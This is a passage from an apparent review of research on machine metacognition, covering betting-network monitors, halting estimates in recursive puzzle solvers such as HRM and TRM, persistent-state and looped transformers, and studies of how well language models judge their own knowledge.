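Pasquali and colleagues treat the networks' results on noisy patterns as performance without awareness, because the share of good bets fell to about chance while accuracy hardly changed. But the networks' metacognitive sensitivity barely changed either. On noisy patterns they bet high four times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. They made fewer high bets overall, probably because noise increases the mismatch between input and output on every trial and the second network kept the threshold it had learned on clear patterns. The networks' problem was therefore a badly placed threshold. GY seems to have lost the signal instead, since GY's bets on faint stimuli carried almost no information about which answers were right.

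A second simulation is better evidence that monitoring can be general. In it, the networks classified strings of letters by whether they followed an artificial grammar. The researchers first trained the monitor on random patterns to bet high whenever the first network's output matched its input. They then erased what the first network had learned, froze the monitor, and trained the first network on the grammar. After a short period of this training, the monitor bet high on 51 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, although it had never learned anything about the grammar. The effect is modest, but a general monitor should show this kind of transfer.

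The comparator uses only the first network's input and output. An outside observer could do the same subtraction, so the comparator gives the pair no privileged access.

For a gambling task, the researchers returned to using hidden activations. The first network chose among four decks of cards, and the second bet on whether the next card would win. Changing only the second network's learning rate determined whether it learned to bet well after the first learned to choose good decks or at the same time. This separates monitoring from performance while keeping the architecture fixed, as the metacognitive explanation requires. However, a bet on the next card can be a prediction about the deck that doesn't assess whether the network's own knowledge is sound. Pasquali and colleagues draw the same distinction and regard this knowledge as still only "in" the system.

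### Whether the monitor improves the task

In all of these simulations the bet changes nothing. The first network gives the same answer whether the second bets high or low, so the pair monitors without control and lacks reflective capacity as defined here. Vargas Mazuera (2025), in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, tested whether a monitor can also improve the task itself. The thesis, written in collaboration with Pasquali and Cleeremans, calls its design MAPS. It combines a betting network with a cascade, in which activation builds up gradually over 50 steps:

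$$a(t) = \alpha \times \text{input} + (1-\alpha)\,a(t-1), \qquad \alpha = 0.02$$

The monitor affects the main network only through training. Betting errors are used to adjust both networks' weights, but the bets are not used to select actions. In the games, the monitor was trained to bet high whenever the latest reward exceeded a running average of recent rewards.

Vargas Mazuera ran the main network with each component alone, with both, and with neither. The perceptual results are averages over 500 runs, but the games had only three runs per version.

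| Task | Neither | Cascade only | Monitor only | Both (MAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight patterns (accuracy) | 95% | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Grammar, long training (accuracy) | 63% | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| Grammar, short training (accuracy) | 54% | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| Seaquest | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 3.06 |
| Asterix | 2.49 | 1.59 | 5.48 | 4.54 |
| Breakout | 6.10 | 6.84 | 6.22 | 8.07 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
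| Freeway | 29.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 34.2 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 34.5 |
| Harvest Closed | 19.5 | 26.1 | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| Chemistry | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Territory | 57.9 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 |

The first five games are simplified Atari games with one learning agent, and the last four involve several.

The monitor alone clearly improved performance only in the grammar task after short training, where accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent. The cascade alone raised it by more than twice as much. The cascade also accounts for all of the improvement on the blindsight patterns and most or all of it in Space Invaders and Harvest Closed. The monitor's apparent improvement in Asterix has a t-score of 2.22, which the thesis counts as significant but which is below 2.78, the usual two-sided cut-off for comparing two groups of three runs.

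Seaquest provides the strongest evidence for combining the two components. The player has to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for oxygen. Neither component helped by itself, but together they more than doubled the score. Results in Harvest Partnership were similar, but the gain was smaller. In Territory, which has the most complicated social rules of the four group games, MAPS did worse than the plain network.

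In the equations for the single-agent games, the first step of the cascade sets each hidden unit to its full value. Since the input does not change, every later step averages that value with itself, so 50 steps should give the same output as one. The apparent effect of the cascade in these games may therefore be chance variation between runs, unless the program carries activations over from one frame to the next, which the equations do not specify. The perceptual results rest on far more runs and are harder to dismiss.

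The thesis also reports that MAPS outperformed an actor-critic learner, a standard design in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value. That claim is based on t-scores against the plain network, and t-scores depend on how much results vary between runs as well as on how good the results are. In actual reward, the actor-critic did much better than MAPS in Space Invaders (59.3 against 26.8), Breakout and Harvest Closed, but much worse in Freeway, where it hardly scored.

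With the monitor, good bets rose from 50 to 86 per cent on the blindsight patterns, and from 14 to 83 per cent in the grammar task after short training. The 14 per cent figure is suspicious because reversing every bet would have given 86 per cent, better than the trained monitor. A fixed habit of betting one way may therefore explain the improvement. Separate rates of high bets on right and wrong answers would settle this, but the thesis does not report them.

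Even a real gain in Seaquest would have two possible causes. The monitor may have given the main network useful information about its own reliability, or training on any second target may have improved the network's hidden states. A control with scrambled betting targets would separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

### Tasks with a known correct uncertainty

Betting experiments score a monitor by whether the network's answers are right, so they don't show how uncertain the network should have been. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks where Bayes' rule gives the correct level of uncertainty exactly. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 20 equally likely options has 4.32 bits.

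In the simpler task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different output. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the next output. Before the $k$th pair, the outputs not yet used are all equally likely, so the correct entropy is

$$H(k) = \log_2(20 - k + 1)$$

After ten pairs, for example, it should be 3.32 bits. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes, and every sequence uses a new one, so the network cannot memorise them.

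The harder task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between states nobody can see and emits a visible symbol from each. Here there are five states and five symbols. Each sequence begins with a fresh set of probabilities for the moves ($T$) and the symbols ($E$), and the correct belief $b_t(j)$ that the process is in state $j$ at time $t$ follows from the previous beliefs:

$$b_t(j) \propto E_j(o_t)\sum_{i} b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

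$T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, so the sum uses the old beliefs to predict the current state. The first factor then gives more weight to states that make the new symbol $o_t$ likely. Unlike in the code task, where evidence only accumulates, old evidence here goes out of date as the hidden state changes.

Agarwal and colleagues trained four types of network on both tasks. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from any earlier position. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, and Mamba is a newer one whose update rule varies with the input. The feedforward network has neither recurrence nor attention and receives the whole sequence at once. The error is the average gap between the network's entropy and the correct entropy.

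| Network | Error on secret codes (bits) | Error on hidden states (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Three very different designs are almost exactly as uncertain as they should be about the codes. On the hidden states, the LSTM does no better than the feedforward network. The LSTM has more parameters (4.77 million) than Mamba (3.77 million) or the transformer (about 2.7 million), so it does not lack capacity.

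Mamba's lead over the transformer is weak evidence that its design is better, because another transformer of about the same size, with settings chosen for the task, reached an error of 0.000075 bits, several hundred times smaller than that of the transformer in the table. If settings can matter that much within one type of network, the LSTM's failure might also be partly due to its training. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their results show what each design achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it could do.

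Their explanation is that the LSTM's gating is too fixed to carry beliefs through changing states. This is not entirely convincing, because an LSTM's gates also respond to the current input and the previous state. Recurrence itself is not the obstacle either, since Mamba is also recurrent. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) mentions later work in which recurrent networks represented the correct beliefs about hidden-state processes, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) calls the resulting pattern independent of architecture. But the LSTM had a considerably harder task, because it had to take in new probabilities with every sequence, while those networks learned a fixed process during training.

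One experiment on the transformer itself comes closer to isolating the effect of a single component. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits on sequences of the length used in training, so a test at that length alone would have suggested that attention in those layers was almost unnecessary. On sequences two and a half times as long, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the complete transformer.

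### Signals that a monitor could use

A network can predict accurately without its uncertainty being easy for a monitor to extract. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by fitting a probe, a simple linear formula for predicting the correct entropy from a network's activations. The probe explained about 40 per cent of the variance in entropy when fitted to Mamba's final layer, but only 0.4 per cent when fitted to the LSTM's. A single direction accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the LSTM's activations, but it was unrelated to how uncertain the network should have been.

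These figures come only from the hidden-state task, where the LSTM had already failed, so they do not establish that an LSTM's uncertainty is unreadable to every monitor. Agarwal and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the codes, where the LSTM's predictions were excellent. The information must be present in some form there, because the network computes its predictions from its final layer. The result therefore shows that a network with poor uncertainty estimates had no readable signal of the correct ones. That is less surprising than finding no readable signal in a network with good estimates.

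The Mamba figure also shows how much a linear probe can miss. Mamba's predictions had almost the correct entropy, yet the probe recovered less than half of the variance. A monitor with its own hidden units, like the one Cleeremans and colleagues built, might recover more. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* notes that a network with hand-picked weights can even solve one such task perfectly without representing the correct beliefs linearly.

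The probe estimates how uncertain an ideal observer would be, while a betting monitor estimates whether this particular network is right. A monitor might therefore learn to spot some of the LSTM's mistakes from states that contain no useful information about the ideal entropy. Researchers could test this by attaching the same betting network to all four designs and comparing its sensitivity on problems where the designs' task errors match.

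The code task gives some support to the metacognitive explanation because networks with attention and two kinds of recurrence reached nearly the same uncertainty. The hidden-state task suggests a narrower role for architecture, which together with training can determine whether there is any good estimate for a monitor to use. Neither result shows metacognition in the networks themselves. Suppose three outputs remain possible in the code task and a network gives each a probability of one third. The network is correctly uncertain about the next output, but it need not have any state that represents this uncertainty. The probability of one third is a first-order prediction about the code. A probe that finds the entropy in the activations shows only that a researcher can extract it. Better evidence of a second-order representation would be a state that researchers could alter to change the network's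 bets or its willingness to answer without changing its prediction.

Large language models also contain signals that a monitor might use. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about hidden-state processes from Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf model given only the sequence of symbols. For all but one process, the activations contained more information about those beliefs than even the correct next-symbol probabilities did. Access to the activations would therefore give a monitor an advantage over one with only the predictions, though an observer who knew the process could work out the same beliefs from the symbols. The probes transferred well between similar versions of a process and poorly between dissimilar ones, so a monitor trained the same way might need retraining whenever the task changed much. Pasquali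 and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their monitor a mismatch signal that meant the same thing for every pattern.

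## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and other recurrent networks

The betting networks judged another network's answers but could not change them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) estimates whether its own answer is right and can use the estimate to stop work on a puzzle. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025) as a recurrent network modelled on the brain. It has only 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. It solved 55 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles on which the language models tested scored zero. It also scored about 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

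### Two modules, an outer loop and a decision to stop

HRM contains two small transformers, each with its own internal state. The fast module updates its state $z_L$ using the slow module's state $z_H$ and the puzzle $x$. After $T$ of these steps, the slow module updates once:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \ \text{ ($T$ times)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \ \text{ (once)}$$

In one segment, the model repeats this cycle a set number of times, then produces a complete answer from the slow state. An outer loop passes both states into a new segment, up to 16 times, so the model can revise the whole grid. During training, the program scores the answer after every segment and immediately adjusts the weights, without tracing errors back into earlier segments. The model therefore learns to improve on whatever state a segment receives.

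After each segment, a small output layer called the Q-head reads the slow state and estimates the value of halting and the value of continuing. It learns both by Q-learning, the method the grid-world learner used. The reward for halting is 1 if the entire grid is right and 0 otherwise, so the estimated value of halting is in effect the probability that the current answer is correct. The value of continuing is the larger of the two values at the next segment. The model stops when the estimate for halting exceeds the estimate for continuing, so it continues if they are 0.3 and 0.8. Estimating the value of halting is metacognitive monitoring, and comparing the two estimates is metacognitive control. However, there is no penalty for taking more time. Once an answer is right and stays right, both values should be 1, and the decision to stop depends on small errors in the estimates.

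The Q-head is the part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model that monitors. The slow and fast modules fit poorly as meta level and object level, because each takes the other's state as input, like the two department heads in Nelson and Narens's example, and neither estimates how well the other is doing.

### Why its makers credited the hierarchy

Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle quickly into a state that further steps barely change. Wang and colleagues argued that HRM avoids this because each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new context, which restarts its computation. They took the idea from the brain, where higher cortical areas change slowly and guide lower, faster ones.

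Wang and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each module's activity effectively used. The slow module used about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3, compared with roughly 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained copy of HRM showed almost no difference between its modules, so the pattern came from training. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and a network could develop such a pattern without depending on it.

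HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as an ordinary transformer of the same size. But HRM has both a hierarchy and a halting mechanism that the transformer lacks, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two features.

### The ARC Prize ablations

The benchmark's organisers separated them in August 2025, in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. They first ran HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32 per cent, compared with 41 per cent on the public tasks. They considered this drop larger than usual, but much smaller than they would expect from a model that had merely fitted the public set. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2 per cent. They then varied the parts of the system and compared scores.

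| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a transformer of equal size | Within about 5 points of HRM, and level with it when there is one outer loop |
| Use more or fewer fast and slow steps than the original two of each | Lower |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight outer loops instead of one | Doubles |
| Learn when to halt in training instead of always running 16 loops | A few points higher |
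| Train with up to 16 loops, then answer after one | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Train only on the tasks used for evaluation | 31% instead of 41% |

The transformer came within 5 points of HRM without any tuning and with less computation, so the hierarchy may add even less than that gap suggests. The outer loop matters much more. Because this loop is a form of recurrence, and therefore also an architectural feature, the result does not rule out an architectural explanation.

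Repeated refinement helps the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mainly during training. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the ARC Prize scores as 19 per cent without refinement and 39 per cent with it. Training with refinement added more than 15 of those 20 points even when the model answered after a single pass. Since a single pass gives the model no opportunity to check or revise its answer, most of the improvement cannot come from reflection on the puzzle it is solving.

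Halting gives the metacognitive explanation little more support. ARC Prize followed the HRM code in running the maximum number of loops at test time, so the few points that halting added must come from training. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that, with halting, HRM spent fewer than two loops on the average Sudoku, which let it cover more puzzles in the same training time. A student does something similar when she stops studying an item once she judges that she knows it. Halting could be useful metacognitive control, but the comparison was with training that always ran 16 loops. A program that stopped at random after the same average number of loops might have gained as much.

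The results may also be specific to ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues found that extra segments at test time helped considerably on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI, where they think most solutions need only a few transformations. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) therefore provide a useful check in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. On Sudoku, they replaced the two four-layer modules with one eight-layer fast module, which performed about as well and trained in less than half the time. They also had HRM stop at test time when its halting mechanism signalled. This saved steps, but accuracy was highest when every puzzle ran to the limit.

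### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) removes HRM's hierarchy and the biological reasoning behind it, and uses a single two-layer network for both kinds of update. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as something like working notes. TRM revises the notes six times, revises the answer once, and repeats.

With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme. Using separate networks for the two updates doubled the parameters and lowered the score to 82.4 per cent. Changing the training method had a larger effect. TRM traces errors back through a whole round of updates to its notes and answer, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau restricted this to the last step, as in HRM, the score fell to 56.5 per cent. Most of TRM's advantage over HRM therefore depends on a training method unrelated to monitoring.

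TRM still needed separate states for notes and answer, since a version with one state scored only 71.9 per cent. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way round this in November 2026. Their model has one state $s$ whose channels are running averages of the network's output:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(\text{norm}(s) + x)$$

The cascade in MAPS has the same form, but in this model each channel has its own rate $a$. A channel with a rate of 1 holds only the latest output, while one with a rate of 1/49 averages over dozens of steps. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. With as many parameters and as much computation as TRM, it scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku-Extreme and 8.4 points higher on a collection of pencil puzzles, and it matched TRM on mazes.

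So the separate states are unnecessary, although different speeds do seem to help. Glass and colleagues think the slow channels help by making the training puzzles harder to memorise. In their runs, a plain one-state model solved over 99 per cent of those puzzles but at most 57.4 per cent of new ones. On this explanation, the slow part would aid learning rather than plan and direct the fast part's computation.

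Networks that did not repeatedly revise their answers performed worse than HRM in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), which compared networks of broadly similar size and training on Sudoku-Extreme. A one-pass transformer and a GRU (a relative of the LSTM) each got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. The GRU read the puzzle in sequence but did not revise its answer. Recurrent transformers with a single state did about as well as HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles. This result supports the architectural explanation only for puzzle-solving, because the comparison did not measure how well each network judged its own answers.

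Rodrigues and Kang also found that the two modules' roles depend on the task. Freezing the slow state early in a Sudoku lowered cell accuracy by about 9 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. In mazes, the fast state carried the unfinished route, and replacing it with the fast state from another maze destroyed about half of the valid paths. A fixed division between a planner and a worker would not produce this reversal.

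### Stuck on a wrong answer

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined HRM's error on individual puzzles. The error usually stayed flat for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never dropped. Averaged across puzzles, it falls smoothly from one segment to the next, which looks like careful refinement. HRM tended to settle on the first stable state it reached, whether or not the answer there was right.

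They measured how bad a wrong grid was by counting repeated digits:

$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\ n_{d,u} - 1)$$

Here $n_{d,u}$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in row, column or box $u$, so a legal grid scores zero. In one example, the model settled on a wrong answer at a shallow local minimum of this score. To reach the solution, it would first have had to pass through grids with slightly more conflicts. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM computes the score, but the score helps explain why a process of small improvements could get stuck.

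HRM also failed on some Sudokus with a single empty cell. On puzzles missing only a cell or a row, it kept the right answer about 75 per cent of the time. In other cases it found the solution and then changed it to a wrong answer, probably because it had trained only on very hard puzzles. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed the problem and raised the Sudoku-Extreme score from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Halting at the right time should improve accuracy on these easy puzzles, since further computation can ruin a correct answer, but Ge and colleagues tested the halting decision only on Sudokus of the usual kind.

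Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. That may describe its search fairly, but a model that fails to escape a wrong answer can still detect that the answer is wrong. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, found this in TRM, whose Q-head gives a single estimate of whether the whole grid is right. On 100 pencil puzzles, the estimate ended near 1 when TRM had succeeded and near 0 when it had failed. Even when the estimate showed that it was stuck, TRM could only apply the same deterministic update again. Running it for 100 times as many segments raised accuracy on the paper's validation puzzles only from 81.2 to 83.4 per cent.

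### Choosing answers by the halting estimate

Sghaier and colleagues left TRM's weights unchanged, added random noise to its working state, ran it many times on each puzzle, and submitted the answer with the highest halting estimate. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs reached the right answer and the other 92 stayed stuck. A majority vote would be little use there, but an accurate monitor can pick out the right answer even if only one run reaches it.

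The table compares ways of choosing among the same runs, with 100 runs per puzzle for the first two rows and 20 for the others. In N-Queens, the solver must complete a board so that no queen attacks another. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any run solved it, so it gives the highest score a perfect monitor could achieve.

| Task | One ordinary run | Most common answer | Highest halting estimate | Any run correct |
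|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil puzzles (validation set) | 81.2% | 86.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Maze-Hard | 83.8% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 95.7% |
| N-Queens, 10 by 10 | 82.4% | 80.9% | 94.9% | not given |
| N-Queens, 16 by 16 | 48.1% | 43.1% | 75.5% | not given |

On the pencil puzzles, picking a noisy run at random gave 80.0 per cent. Picking at random is equivalent to using a monitoring signal that carries no information, so the monitor added 14.6 points with the weights, noise and number of runs unchanged. This comparison is very close to the test that the metacognitive explanation needs, and the result supports that explanation.

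The halting estimate does not always beat voting. On mazes it did worse, although nearly 96 per cent of the mazes had at least one correct run. On a sample of Sudoku-Extreme with 25 runs per puzzle, both methods peaked at 98.5 per cent. Stronger noise then cut the halting estimate's score to 80.0 per cent, while voting lost less than 4 points. The Q-head had presumably learned to assess states that TRM normally reaches, and heavy noise produced unfamiliar ones.

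Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the method helps least where answers are hard to verify. A repeated digit is visible in a finished Sudoku, but checking that a path is the shortest requires comparing it with other paths. If they are right, the Q-head may be checking the answer much as an outside observer would, without privileged access or a second-order representation. The Q-head still meets the definition of reflective capacity once a program acts on its estimate.

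Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes to identify which cells were right from HRM's internal states, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent by the last step. Erasing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than erasing random ones, so it is uncertain whether HRM uses this information while it revises.

A better solver also needs a monitor less. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Es'kin and Smorkalov, 2026) describes a model trained with extra penalties that push its internal state towards a stable resting point. The model reached 93.7 per cent on Sudoku-Extreme, more than 6 points above TRM. Ren and Liu reached 96.9 per cent with HRM by combining easier training puzzles with a vote over relabelled puzzles and several saved versions of the model. They counted only runs that the model itself had halted, so their result does not separate the effect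 of its self-assessment from that of voting.

### Persistent state in a language model

None of the makers of these puzzle solvers needed to claim that their networks were aware of themselves. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, comes closer to that claim. An ordinary transformer keeps a record of earlier tokens for its attention layers, but the rest of its internal state starts afresh with each token. The State Stream Transformer saves the output $C$ of every layer and mixes a little of it into the same layer at the next pass:

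$$h_{\text{blend}} = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{norm}(C_{t-1})$$

The best value of $\alpha$ was about 2.7 per cent. Aviss made this change to Llama 3.1 8B without retraining, and usually ran the network two to four times before producing each token. The altered model wrote about its own state in ways the original did not, and scored higher on two reasoning benchmarks. Aviss attributes both results to metacognition made possible by persistent state.

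The two versions had the same weights, random seed and hardware, and always chose the most probable next token, so neither training nor chance explains the difference. But these controls don't show whether the carried-over state acted as a useful memory or as a small disturbance to the network. The altered model also repeated words, as in "Why did did the coffee bean go to the doctor?", which suggests that disturbance was part of the effect. A better control would mix in an equally large state from an unrelated text. Another would run several passes per token with nothing carried over, since extra computation alone could improve the answers.

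The claim about metacognition is even weaker, because the evidence for it is what the model wrote, which could be imitation. To show state awareness, Aviss would need to change the stored state in a known way and find that the model's reports changed to match.

Aviss (2026) made a better comparison in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, training a 27-billion-parameter model with the state stream and an otherwise identical model without it on the same examples. The model with the state stream scored 61.11 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, 15.15 points more than the other. However, this score assumes an oracle that knows which of four depths of computation suits each question. Four independent blind guesses among four options would include the right answer 68 per cent of the time. The model's four attempts are far from independent, so its gain is not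 just luck, but the score gives little indication of what the model could achieve on its own.

The oracle supplies the judgement that reflective capacity requires. Aviss acknowledges that the model has no built-in way to signal that it has thought for long enough, and trained a separate probe to predict from the model's first internal state whether more computation would preserve or spoil the answer. Persistent state may therefore provide information for a monitor, as in the betting networks, without doing the monitoring.

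### Internal loops and written reasoning

Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before producing each token. HRM belongs to this family, and *Mimir* (2026) extends its two-module design to a language model with well over a billion parameters. In *LoopCoder-v2*, the clearest test of looping at this scale, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same data and tuning to train four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from scratch, with one to four loops.

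A second loop raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, from 43.0 to 64.4 per cent. A third reduced it to 27.6. To save time, Yang and colleagues run the loops in parallel, and from the second loop onwards each token receives its neighbour's previous state instead of its own. They argue that this mismatch does about the same harm at every loop while the benefit of looping shrinks, so the collapse may come from the shortcut rather than from looping itself. Their training controls are the strongest among these language-model studies. But every version ran a fixed number of loops, so a gain from the second loop shows the value of more computation, not of deciding when to use it.

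*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why written reasoning can partly replace an internal loop. Within one pass, information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a conclusion from a high layer cannot reach the low layers that process the next token. If the model writes the conclusion down, the low layers can then read it as input. A transformer can sometimes avoid the problem by recomputing what it needs. For example, to find whether a list of $n$ items contains an odd number of ones, it can combine neighbouring items in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about $\log_2 n$ layers. Planning and other tasks whose steps depend on one another offer fewer such shortcuts.

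This makes it hard to defend the claim that reflection requires a recurrent network. A transformer that writes and rereads its reasoning already has a loop, which runs through the text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the comparison precise with a mathematical construction in which a looped transformer carries out much of a written chain of reasoning internally. With $L$ loops, only every $L$th step appears as text. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and the paper predicts that learning will become harder as $L$ grows because the examples leave out more of the steps. Leaving out steps also makes it harder for a model to correct itself by rereading. With eight loops, it could reread only one step in eight and would need some internal signal, such as a halting estimate, to catch mistakes in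 the other seven.

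## Language models judging what they know

Almost all large language models are transformers. If the type of network explained how well a system judges its own knowledge, these models should be about equally good at it. Large differences between them would need another explanation.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reports much of the early work on whether language models can judge what they know. When large models answered multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probability they assigned to their chosen option roughly matched how often such choices were right. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they knew the answer, but these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

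A first-order process alone could explain the first result, and a model that states how sure it is may be imitating people. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tried to avoid both problems by borrowing from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

### Two games that avoid self-report

In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many right answers as possible for its team by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate. The prompt includes an invented record of earlier questions that shows how good the teammate is. Each model had already answered all the questions in a separate test, so Ackerman could check whether it gave the teammate the ones it had got wrong.

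Ackerman tested 17 models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025. The questions were 447 science problems from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

A model could do well just by passing on questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore statistically removed the effects of features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. Many models had a significant correlation on at least one set of questions, but few had one on all four.

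Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be confident and still answer incorrectly. Answer probabilities were available for some models, so for these models Ackerman used the entropy over the multiple-choice options instead. The highest correlation with the decision then rose to nearly 0.5. The models were using their uncertainty to some extent, but the probabilities were a mediocre guide to correctness, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

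The models' team scores were worse than these correlations suggest. A player can match the better team member's score without judging individual questions, by always answering or always delegating. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat that policy on any set of questions, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA, and most models scored substantially lower than the policy would have. Some delegated too rarely even when their teammate had a perfect record. Nearly all of OpenAI's models answered too often, which Ackerman attributes to post-training. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. A low score in this game can therefore come from poor control as well as poor monitoring.

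The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt does not show the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes a share $g$ of its answers in the game and $n$ in the neutral version, its score is

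$$\text{lift} = \frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

A model that changed 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the game would score 0.5, which is about the highest score any model got.

Models could also raise this score by guessing, picking an implausible option or adding noise to their choices. Models that guessed would have chance accuracy on questions they had previously got wrong. Models that picked implausible options would avoid the option they had ranked second, and models that added noise would give answers with higher entropy. Ackerman could check for all three signs in 12 models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a higher score on both sets of questions that none of the three strategies explained.

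Ackerman interprets this as self-modelling, but a simpler process might be enough. The model could begin to compute its usual answer, and the words "your answer was incorrect" could make the leading option less likely. This would use information from inside the model, but the model would not need to represent the answer as its own.

The OpenAI models that did best in this game were also among the least likely to delegate, so success in one game poorly predicts success in the other. Newer models tended to do better in both, but all the models are now more than a year old.

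### How informative confidence is

Cacioli has withdrawn some of the best-known M-ratios for language models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 224,000 trials of factual questions. Liu and colleagues cite earlier versions of the study for a comparison of base and post-trained Llama 3 and for an example of AUROC and M-ratio ranking models in opposite orders. The July 2026 version drops the M-ratios. The measure requires a task with two options, which a question such as "Which city does this singer come from?" does not offer. Cacioli had also calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio to be close to 1.

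The replacement, which comes from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, needs no such choice:

$$\text{metacognitive information} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Agent A in the earlier example would score about 0.33 and Agent B zero. For the language models, Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The accuracy figures in the table are for TriviaQA, and the last column gives accuracy when a model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about. Natural Questions is a second set of factual questions.

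| Model | Accuracy | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions | Accuracy on confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 | 80.1% |

Models with similar accuracy, such as Mistral and the post-trained Llama, can differ considerably in how informative their confidence is. This difference can change which model is more accurate in use. Gemma is the most accurate of the four when they answer every question, but the post-trained Llama is more accurate than Gemma when each answers only the half it is most confident about.

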